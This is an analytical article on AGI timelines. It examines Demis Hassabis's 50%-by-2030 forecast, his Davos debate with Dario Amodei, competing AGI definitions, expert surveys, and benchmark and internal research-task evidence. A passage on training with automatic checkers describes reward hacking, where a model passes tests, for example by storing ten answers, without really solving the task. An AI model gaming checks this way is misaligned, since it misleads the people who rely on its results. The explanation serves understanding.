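# A 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030: the reasoning behind cautious forecasts

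## The forecast and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with human-level ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks. A forecast of when AI will reach that level, or any other stated level, is called a timeline. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. That made the end of the decade his median date, the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of having happened.

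By October 2026 Hassabis was speaking of two to three years, so the 50% figure no longer reflects his opinion. The reasons he gave for it can still be tested against evidence, whatever date he now prefers, because they are claims about how AI research works, how natural science works and what current AI systems lack.

Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought the company in 2014. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold2, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. In August 2026, he stopped running the laboratory day to day and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind's 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Dario Amodei, who argued against him for a shorter timeline, previously worked at OpenAI and is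 the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, so both men see new systems before the public does, and both have a commercial interest in how close people believe AGI to be.

### The exchange at Davos

The two shared a stage in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, opened by asking Amodei whether he still stood by a forecast he had made in Paris a year earlier. He had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 there would be a model that could do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields. (The Forum published a transcript made by speech recognition, so individual words may be wrong.)

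Amodei said he did not expect it to turn out "that far off". In the mechanism he described, companies make models that are good at coding and AI research, and those models help produce the next generation sooner. The new models are better at the same work, and the cycle repeats. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote code themselves and only edited what the model wrote. He thought a model might do most or all of a software engineer's job from end to end in perhaps six to 12 months. He also named parts of the cycle that AI cannot easily speed up, including chip manufacturing and model training. He thought the whole process could take a few years but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

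Minton Beddoes then called Hassabis "a little more cautious", cited his own 50% figure, and asked whether he stood by it and what had changed. "I'm still on the same kind of timeline," he said. So at Davos the moderator stated the figure and Hassabis agreed, although Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Hassabis gave it himself. Later in the session, Hassabis said AGI was "five to 10 years away", a range that starts after the end of the decade.

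When the talk turned to jobs, Amodei offered a diagnosis of their disagreement. He said it "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding". Closing the loop, in the sense both men gave it, means that AI systems carry out the research that produces better AI systems, with no human needed in the cycle. (Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the Forum who introduced the recording, explained the phrase more loosely, as any system that acts, observes the result and adapts.)

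Amodei's diagnosis seems only partly right. Hassabis agreed with him about coding, saying he could "definitely see that working" for coding and mathematics. He doubted how much else would follow once machines do the coding, including in the rest of AI research and the sciences. Amodei allowed that Hassabis might be right. Asked at the end what would have changed by their next meeting, both named AI systems building AI systems as the thing to watch.

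### Five premises

Hassabis has not set his case out as a list. Put together from the Davos session and from other remarks he made that week, it comes to this:

1. The target is every cognitive capability that humans have.
2. AI automates first the work whose output someone can check.
3. Natural science needs experiments, and experiments are slow.
4. Posing the question is harder than answering it, and one or two ingredients for doing so may be missing.
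5. The self-improvement loop may therefore not close soon without humans.

The first premise is a definition of what a system must do to count as AGI. In an interview at Davos with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which Marcus (2026) quotes at length in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said that AGI must show all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all". He included the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, as well as physical skill, which brings in robotics. He said current systems were "nowhere near". Other forecasters set a lower bar, and the choice of definition has a large effect on the forecast date. Under Hassabis's definition, AGI arrives only when the last capability does, so a system could do nearly all office work better than people and still fall short because it could not think of a new theory.

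Hassabis and Amodei agree most on premise 2. Programs can be tested and proofs can be checked, so a developer can generate many attempts, keep the good ones and train on them. Coding and mathematics also dominate the usual measures of progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. If premise 2 is true, quick gains on such measures are good evidence of progress in coding and mathematics but weaker evidence of progress in everything else. Hassabis gave an example of this unevenness at a summit in India in February 2026. He said that systems able to win gold medals at the International Mathematical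 Olympiad can still get elementary mathematics wrong if someone words the question a certain way, Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial general intelligence may be just 5 to 7 years away*.

In chemistry or physics, by contrast, a new compound or a prediction may have to be tested before anyone knows whether it is right, and Hassabis said at Davos that this "will all take longer". The delay in premise 3 comes from this testing, not from nature being too complicated for AI to learn. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis proposed that evolution and other processes of selection have given natural systems a structure that a neural network can probably learn, and he defended the idea in a July 2025 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). The argument has a gap. Slow experiments hold up discoveries, but it is less obvious that they hold up the arrival of a system with a physicist's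 abilities, since a human physicist is no less intelligent for having to wait a year for a result. They do if AI systems need experimental results to acquire those abilities, or if developers need those results to tell whether a system has the abilities.

Premise 4 has two halves, and Hassabis is surer of the first. Coming up with the question, the theory or the hypothesis is "much much harder", he said, than solving a problem that someone has already posed. His standard example is Einstein's general relativity. About the missing ingredients he was tentative: there "may be" one or two. In a later talk at Davos he was more specific about the gaps, and Kahn lists them:

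- learning from only a few examples
- continual learning, which is the ability of a deployed system to keep what it learns from experience and build on it
- better long-term memory
- better reasoning and planning

A month before Davos, he had also guessed that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs on the level of the Transformer or AlphaGo, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). The Transformer is the neural-network design behind today's language models, and AlphaGo is the DeepMind system that beat a top Go player in 2016. Breakthroughs of that size are rare, and their timing can't be planned.

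Premise 5 bears directly on Amodei's mechanism. Hassabis called the full closing of the loop "an unknown". He thought it possible but saw two obstacles. The first is hardware. If AGI includes robots, the cycle includes machines that someone has to build and run, and they may limit its speed. The second is that in messy domains, where nobody can check an answer quickly, closing the loop "may need AGI itself". If so, the loop cannot produce AGI in those domains, because AGI would have to exist before the loop could start.

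The premises can't simply be added together, because the argument allows two routes to AGI. If the loop closes, automated researchers might find the missing ingredients themselves, and premise 4 would cause much less delay than it appears to. Otherwise, people have to find them. Hassabis said at the end of the session that if self-improvement didn't "deliver the goods on its own", continual learning and world models (models that predict how the physical world behaves) would have to work. A late date therefore requires both that the loop stays open and that human researchers are slow. Hassabis argued mainly for the first. For the second, he only guessed at the number of breakthroughs and did not estimate how long each would take.

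None of the five premises contains a number either, and people who accept them can reach very different dates. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, agrees with what Hassabis told Kantrowitz and concludes that AGI will not come this decade.

### How his dates moved

The oldest figure in the series is Legg's, and it is second-hand. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, Hassabis said on the podcast 20VC in April 2026 that Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years. Hassabis added that "we're pretty much on track". He was recalling the prediction 16 years later and has a stake in it, so his account deserves less weight than a document from 2010 would.

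During 2025 Hassabis stated his AGI forecast in two ways. In March he told reporters in London that AGI would begin to emerge in five to 10 years, according to StartupCafe's *Director general Google DeepMind*, which cites CNBC. In May, on stage with Google co-founder Sergey Brin, he put it around 2030, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025). He gave the 50% chance by 2030 in the July interview with Fridman. In December he again said five to 10 years. He presented none of these as a change of mind, and the differences may reflect the occasion more than new evidence.

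His forecast changed in 2026. At the summit in India in February, he gave a range of five to eight years. He didn't explain why he had cut two years from the upper end, and he spent much of the conversation on AI's lack of consistency, learning after deployment, and coherent planning over years. Hindustan Times also paraphrases him as saying that autonomous systems at the level of a PhD student were probably more than a decade away. That is hard to reconcile with human-level AI in eight years, and the paper may have misreported him. In April he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, and said that his view had not changed since 2010.

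Hassabis explained a shorter date only once, in May 2026. In an interview after Google's developer conference, reported in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said that AGI could come in four years or sooner because he had grown more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. His evidence was the progress of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. His central estimate was still 2030, but he now thought 2029 was possible. He also described "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents were making engineers much more productive. This is weaker than a closed loop, since it still involves engineers. About ten days after the conference, he told an audience at Stanford "2030 plus or minus a year", which led Marcus to contrast his January and May positions.

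When he took up his new post in August, he called AGI "close at hand", according to *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. In October, a Wall Street Journal profile, reprinted by Mint, said he expected it in two to three years. He offered no reason beyond the remark "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of the change to agents, but the remarks it cites as support date from May.

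| Date of statement | What he said | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (recalled in 2026) | Legg: 20 years | 2030 | The Decoder |
| March 2025 | five to 10 years | 2030–2035 | StartupCafe |
| July 2025 | 50% by 2030 | median 2030 | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| December 2025 | five to 10 years | 2030–2035 | Axios |
| January 2026 | five to 10 years; "same kind of timeline" as the 50% | 2031–2036 | World Economic Forum |
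| February 2026 | five to eight years | 2031–2034 | Hindustan Times |
| April 2026 | "very good chance" within five years | by 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | 2030 central, 2029 possible | 2029–2030 | Axios |
| Around the end of May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 | Marcus |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 | Mint |

The Journal's profile describes the October figure as a step down from "three to five years" earlier in 2026. The change is larger if measured from Davos, and Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that other outlets reported longer windows in January and February. Between January and October, Hassabis's range moved from 2031–2036 to 2028–2029. The nine months that passed explain none of that shift, since they bring the event closer without changing its date.

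A lower bar does not explain it either, because in October he still described AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, which leaves premise 1 unchanged. The reasons he gave in May concern the missing ingredients in premise 4 and the loop in premise 5. He spoke of growing confidence about both but did not name a breakthrough that had already happened. Koray Kavukcuoglu, his successor as head of Google DeepMind, went further in November 2026. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he credited the laboratory's faster pace to AI systems that help develop the next models, and added that human oversight would remain essential. This is evidence for Amodei's mechanism from inside the laboratory whose founder doubted it, but it is a company's account of its own progress and does not measure how much the systems contributed.

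### Cautious by whose standard

In January 2026, Hassabis's forecast of a 50% chance by 2030 was more cautious than those of other AI laboratory heads. Amodei spoke at Davos of AI better than humans at everything in one to two years, "maybe a little longer". Kahn reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had said the world was already beginning to slip past AGI towards something smarter. Elon Musk had given 2026 as his date. By October the gap had largely closed, with Hassabis's two to three years from then meaning 2028 or 2029, and Amodei's one to two years from January meaning 2027 or 2028.

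The same forecast is early compared with most surveys of AI experts, in some cases by decades, and compared with the views of critics of the current technology. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said at Davos that large language models, the kind of system Google and Anthropic build, will never reach humanlike intelligence and that the field needs a different approach. Hassabis took a milder position that week. He expected that language models would need additions and that someone would find them within about a decade.

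## What counts as human-level cognitive capability

Hassabis described the target in Premise 1 most fully in a Davos interview, which Kantrowitz (2026) printed in full in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. He said AGI must "exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". In mathematics, the system must come up with a breakthrough conjecture of its own. In physics, it must produce a new theory on the level of general relativity. In art, it must create a new genre, as Picasso or Mozart did, rather than a pastiche of existing work. A single system needs the potential to do this in every domain. He added physical intelligence "on top of that", and his standard for it was the elite athletes who were in Davos that week.

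He also expects AGI to be consistent across tasks. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025, he contrasted it with "jagged" intelligence, which is very good at some things and badly flawed at others. That September, at a technology conference called the All-In Summit, he said it was "nonsense" to call current systems PhD intelligences, since they reach that level in some skills but not in all, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). He told Kantrowitz that learning is "almost a defining feature" of AGI, because by "general" he means able to acquire new knowledge in any domain.

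The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports that Hassabis said "My definition of AGI has never changed" at the summit in India in February 2026. The core does seem stable, but only some versions include physical skill. When he gave the 50% figure in July 2025, he spoke of matching the cognitive functions of the brain and did not require athletic ability, but six months later he did. Robotics may well progress at a different speed from the rest of AI, so it matters which version a given date refers to, and he has not made that clear.

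### How Hassabis would test for it

It is hard to check whether a system meets a definition that covers every cognitive ability. On the Fridman podcast, Hassabis proposed a brute-force test on "tens of thousands of cognitive tasks" that humans can do. Developers might also give the system to a few hundred of the world's top experts for a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. If they found none, he said, one could be pretty confident that the system was fully general. He gave no pass mark for the tasks and did not say what makes a flaw obvious.

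Fridman objected that experts would soon take the system's strengths for granted and focus on any remaining weakness, though humans have obvious weaknesses too. He suggested looking for a single astonishing achievement, like AlphaGo's move 37, a strategy new to Go. Hassabis agreed, but kept the blanket testing as a check on consistency. For creativity, he would look for what he called "lighthouse moments", such as a system inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go, which nobody could mark against an answer key.

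Hassabis's best-known proposal of this kind is the Einstein test. Developers would train a system only on text written up to a certain year, its knowledge cut-off, and see whether it arrives at a theory that Einstein published later. Reports give different years, mainly because Hassabis has used three.

| When he said it | Cut-off | What the system must find | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1900 | special and general relativity | Lex Fridman Podcast |
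| September 2025 | 1901 | special relativity (1905) | The Singju Post |
| February 2026 | 1911 | general relativity (1915) | The News International |

HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), which draws on the news agencies EFE and Agerpres, also gives 1911 as the cut-off in the February speech. The Chinese article *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) dates the test to February but gives the cut-off as 1901 and says the test requires all of Einstein's famous 1905 papers, including those on Brownian motion and the photoelectric effect. The article probably mixes up the two occasions.

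The versions differ in difficulty. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. A system with a 1911 cut-off would therefore start with much of the groundwork for general relativity, whereas in the July 2025 version it would have to develop the theory from what was known in 1900.

Hassabis has also given different accounts of what passing the test would prove. In July 2025 he wanted several such achievements in different domains, along with a check for weaknesses in other areas. In September 2025 he said a pass would mean that "perhaps we're nearing an AGI". In February 2026, The News International quoted him as saying that a system that passed would be AGI. Only the July standard fits his definition, because a system could rediscover relativity and still be unable to learn a new job or count reliably.

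### A bar that almost no human meets

The Einstein test is an odd measure of human-level ability because almost nobody could pass it. Kantrowitz raised a similar objection with Hassabis, saying that people would call a system that did all those things superintelligent. Hassabis replied, "Of course not." He argued that human brains can come up with new theories, however rarely, because Einstein and Feynman did. He reserves the word "superintelligence" for what no brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or plugging weather satellites into one's head.

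This seems a fair reply on creativity. People say that humans can run a mile in under four minutes, although very few can, because they mean that human bodies are capable of it. The reply does less to justify the word "all". No one has equalled both Einstein in physics and Picasso in painting, so a system that did would be more capable overall than any person who has ever lived.

Hassabis may have meant something milder. He told Kantrowitz that the system should "potentially" be able to do this across domains, which may mean that one design must be able to learn to become an Einstein or a Mozart, as one kind of brain can, without being both at once. Forecasters would then mainly need to predict when AI will have a general ability to learn. If a finished system must instead have every peak ability at the same time, AGI would be well beyond any individual human and should come later. His remarks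 on learning suggest the milder reading, but his plan to have experts search every field for flaws suggests the stricter one.

### Other targets under similar names

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system can fail at a good deal of paid work and still qualify, and unpaid activities do not count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition but requires only that the system work "at or above human level".

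Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" that can work alone on tasks taking hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its intellectual standard is close to Hassabis's, except that it covers "most" fields and Hassabis requires all of them. In January 2025, according to a second-hand quotation in Free Press Journal, Amodei forecast AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". This is a looser description, because a system could meet it without matching the best human at anything.

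The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers about two milestones. Its page on the 2023 survey defines the first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as "AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labour, is reached when machines "could be built" that do the work of any occupation better than people and at lower cost. Both milestones require AI to cost less than human workers, a condition Hassabis leaves out. A system that reasoned like Einstein but cost far more than a physicist's salary could meet his definition without counting as HLMI.

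### How much the wording moves the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. The 10% dates were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

It would be easy to conclude that the choice of definition can move AGI by 69 years. But the gap runs in the wrong direction. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour, as AI Impacts defines it, should therefore come no later than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues write that it also requires economic deployment, which would account for a delay, but the definition asks only that the machines "could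 be built". (Language models did the primary drafting of the RAND report, under human direction and review, so a slip of this kind is not very surprising.)

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers assign respondents to question versions at random, so the gap does not come from asking two different kinds of people either. The wording probably changes what people imagine. Perhaps "every task" makes them think of a list of short exercises, while "any occupation" makes them think of a surgeon's whole career. If so, the 69-year gap mostly reflects how unsettled researchers' views are, and little or none of it reflects a real interval between two events.

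The form of the question also affects forecasts. Some respondents receive a probability, such as 50%, and name the year by which HLMI has that chance of arriving. Others receive a year and name the probability. A person with firm beliefs should give consistent answers either way, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

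The survey is otherwise careful by the standards of its field. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors, kept the topic vague in the invitation and paid people to take part. About 15% answered. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but it also reports biases it found. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to reply and, on average, expected HLMI sooner, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

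AI Impacts published a fourth round in September 2026. The table compares its main results, as reported in Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), with those of the two previous rounds.

| Year of answers | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

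Both dates have moved closer and the gap has nearly halved, but the organisers still cannot explain why it is so large. They collected the answers in December 2024, so the 2026 edition does not reflect the models of 2025 and 2026. The response rate was 10%, and they analysed 1,580 responses. They think the sample probably contains too few researchers from the frontier companies, which now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list.

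The survey's HLMI median of 2042 is 12 years later than Hassabis's 2030. The form of the question alone can produce a difference of that size, so the exact number isn't very meaningful. Still, a large group of published researchers, asked about a similarly demanding target, did not share his date.

### Four hard cases

The differences between these definitions are clearest when a system meets some and fails others, which has already happened. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments, like video games without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal, and humans can solve every environment. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's input. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*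 (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context.

Whether the second score should count depends on what "the system" includes. In January, Kantrowitz had asked Hassabis whether a model with a lot of hard-coded parts could ever be AGI. Hassabis began with "No", then said it depended on how much was hard-coded, and spoke warmly of hybrid systems such as AlphaGo, which combines a neural network with a search procedure. By that standard, OpenAI's additions are acceptable if they would help with almost any long task, but not if they mainly suit this benchmark, because the generality would then come from the engineers.

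Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of AGI under Hassabis's definition, because coping with unfamiliar games is one ability among many. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI. However, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report that relays the news agency's article. By October 2026, estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from possibly now, at OpenAI, to Hassabis's two to three years, partly because they define AGI differently.

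Definitions of human-level AI could also disagree about a system that proves famous conjectures but cannot learn on the job. Hassabis would reject it because other people posed the conjectures and because the system keeps nothing from its experience. He told Kantrowitz that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve" (questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left open), and that nobody had yet solved the problem of a model that changes as it learns. The system would also fall short of HLMI if even one task depended on skills that a worker builds up over months. It might meet OpenAI's definition if good notes and a long working memory could replace learning in most paid jobs. The lack of continual learning could therefore delay AGI by several years under one definition and hardly at all under another.

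A system that outdoes most people but not the best would meet Amodei's "almost all humans" wording but not his Nobel standard or Hassabis's standard. Some researchers think such systems already exist. In an October 2026 poll, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and the poll was online. Even so, they suggest a much earlier arrival than the median of 2050 that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports for an expert panel, on condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute asked about a system better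 than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That higher bar plausibly explains some of the difference, but not all of it, because the two surveys asked different groups.

The last case is a system with no body. Amodei's definition explicitly allows for it. HLMI excludes it, because "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing. Whether it could do "most" of the work in OpenAI's definition depends on how much of the economy's value comes from manual work. Hassabis would have rejected such a system in January 2026, but the definition he gave with his 50% figure doesn't clearly rule it out.

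If human-level capability includes physical ability, the forecast has to include the time needed to develop and manufacture robots. At the All-In Summit, Hassabis expected a "wow moment" in robotics within a couple of years, but he said that a company that builds factories too early commits itself to a design, and someone may invent a better robot six months later. Better AI research alone would not remove that problem.

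### What the definition commits Hassabis to

AGI in Hassabis's sense requires every capability, so it can be no more likely by 2030 than the least likely of them. His 50% forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance each for a system that invents theories as Einstein did and one that learns continually. If he meant the Davos version, it also implies at least a 50% chance for a robot with the physical skill of an athlete, a field in which he said AI was "still way off". A forecaster whose definition requires AI to do only "most" work can ignore the slowest capabilities, and will get an earlier date from the same beliefs about progress.

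For any one forecaster, a higher bar can only make the predicted date later. But forecasters with higher bars don't always predict later dates than other forecasters. Hassabis has one of the highest bars, yet his date is 12 years earlier than the AI Impacts median and 20 years earlier than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. His definition cannot explain his early date, so he must expect faster progress than most of the people in those surveys, at least on the capabilities he thinks will come last. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that substantial disagreement remains when people use the same definition and look at the same data.

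## Why work that can be checked is automated first

Premise 2 concerns the order in which AI acquires human capabilities. Hassabis said at Davos that he could more easily see AI automating coding and mathematics, "partly because they're verifiable what the output is", according to the World Economic Forum transcript. A task is verifiable if someone can check its output quickly, cheaply and reliably. Other reasons may also contribute, such as the many expert programmers AI companies already employ. But checking matters a great deal because of how developers train current models.

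### How a model learns from a checker

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it learns from the results of its own attempts. With an automatic checker, one round works like this:

1. The developer gives the model a problem, such as an equation to solve or a program to write.
2. The model makes several attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
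3. A program scores each attempt, often with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

In a common version, the size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's score minus the average score for that problem. If four of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model solves some of the time.

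In mathematics and coding, AI can help produce that supply. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, explains that a model can write many mathematics problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Developers also build software environments that resemble video games, where a model can try different actions and score points for the outcome.

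The speed of the checker limits how much practice the model gets. A program that takes one second per attempt can score about 600,000 attempts in a week on a single machine, while a laboratory test that takes a week scores only one. A laboratory can run many tests side by side, but each needs materials, equipment and usually staff.

Even a small error rate in the checker matters, because most attempts at hard problems are wrong. Suppose one attempt in 100 is right, and the checker passes every right attempt but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it passes 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones. More than four-fifths of the attempts the model learns to repeat are then wrong.

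A checker can also work perfectly and measure the wrong thing. For example, if a developer wants a program that sorts any list but tests it on only ten lists, a program that stores the ten answers will pass every test without being able to sort anything else. Training rewards this trick as much as a real solution, and the trick may be easier to find. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is more likely when each check takes few resources, because a model that makes millions of attempts has more chances to find a flaw in the score.

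### Four tasks, from proofs to physics

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, doubts that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, he explains that a whole field is verifiable when machines can generate unlimited training data and check it almost perfectly, entirely in software, without waiting for people or the physical world. He expects "narrow superintelligence" in such fields and thinks it already exists in games such as chess and Go.

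Few kinds of work meet that standard fully. The times below are rough, but they differ so much that the exact values hardly matter.

| Task | How someone checks it | Time for one check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof-checking program goes through every step | Seconds to minutes | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended |
| Program with tests | A computer runs it on chosen inputs | Seconds to hours | Other inputs, and whether people can maintain the code |
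| New compound | A chemist makes it and measures a property | Days to months | Other properties; a medicine also needs years of trials |
| Physical theory | Physicists derive a prediction and measure it | Often years or decades | Rival theories that predict the same result |

Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers tested its prediction about the bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1919. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson, a particle, in 1964 and did not find it until 2012. Checking a theory against existing data is faster. Einstein could immediately compare his equations with a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, and an AI model could likewise score its theories against old data. But many wrong theories also fit old data, so this check is not very reliable.

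Whether a task can be checked automatically depends on its form as well as its subject. Even in mathematics and coding, Hassabis's two examples, some work cannot be. A proof written in ordinary prose may take human referees months to check, and a program cannot have a complete set of tests if the client does not yet know what he wants.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, each with a definite answer that a program can check. When Epoch, a research organisation, launched Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

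The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The early scores may have been too low, because a wrong answer key marks right answers as wrong. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the sound ones. The rise in 14 months was therefore real and very large. The errors also show how hard it is to check answers reliably, even in mathematics.

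This is what premise 2 predicts for a verifiable field. It says little about the rest of the premise, which requires slower progress elsewhere.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

The most direct evidence on less tidy work comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and graph points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose, but a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

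Excluding uncertain outcomes makes the figures more dependable, but it probably also removes much of the work that is hardest to check. The success rates may therefore be too high for research as a whole.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). The trend could overstate agents' progress if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit them, or understate it if researchers came to trust them with harder ones.

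OpenAI also reported success by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with additional figures from Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, and a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
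| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

This order is unexpected given premise 2. Communication is near the top, though no program can judge whether a message to colleagues is good, while code for running models, which a computer can test, is at the bottom. One explanation is that the coding tasks are longer and harder. Another is that the classifier is stricter where it can run a test and more readily accepts plausible writing. If the second explanation is right, the table understates how far agents lag on work that is hard to check. In either case, verifiability is not the only thing that determines which tasks agents can do.

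Google has published a similar chart, though for only one period. Naam estimates from it that Google's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development in October, although AI was automating some components of the work. A month later Kavukcuoglu credited AI systems with speeding up the laboratory's work. Both statements can be true if the speed-up was limited to those components or was recent.

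### How large is the gap?

Naam compares these figures with the time horizons that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures on software tasks that a program can score. In September he put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at three hours on METR's tasks. He estimated about 15 minutes for OpenAI's internal research tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

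He had no METR measurements for OpenAI's newest models, so he estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. As a rule of thumb, five more points on the index correspond to a doubling of METR's horizon. He estimated about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. He also used the 11-hour horizon that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, gave for July 2026. These horizons are 16 and 44 times as long as the 15 minutes he found inside OpenAI.

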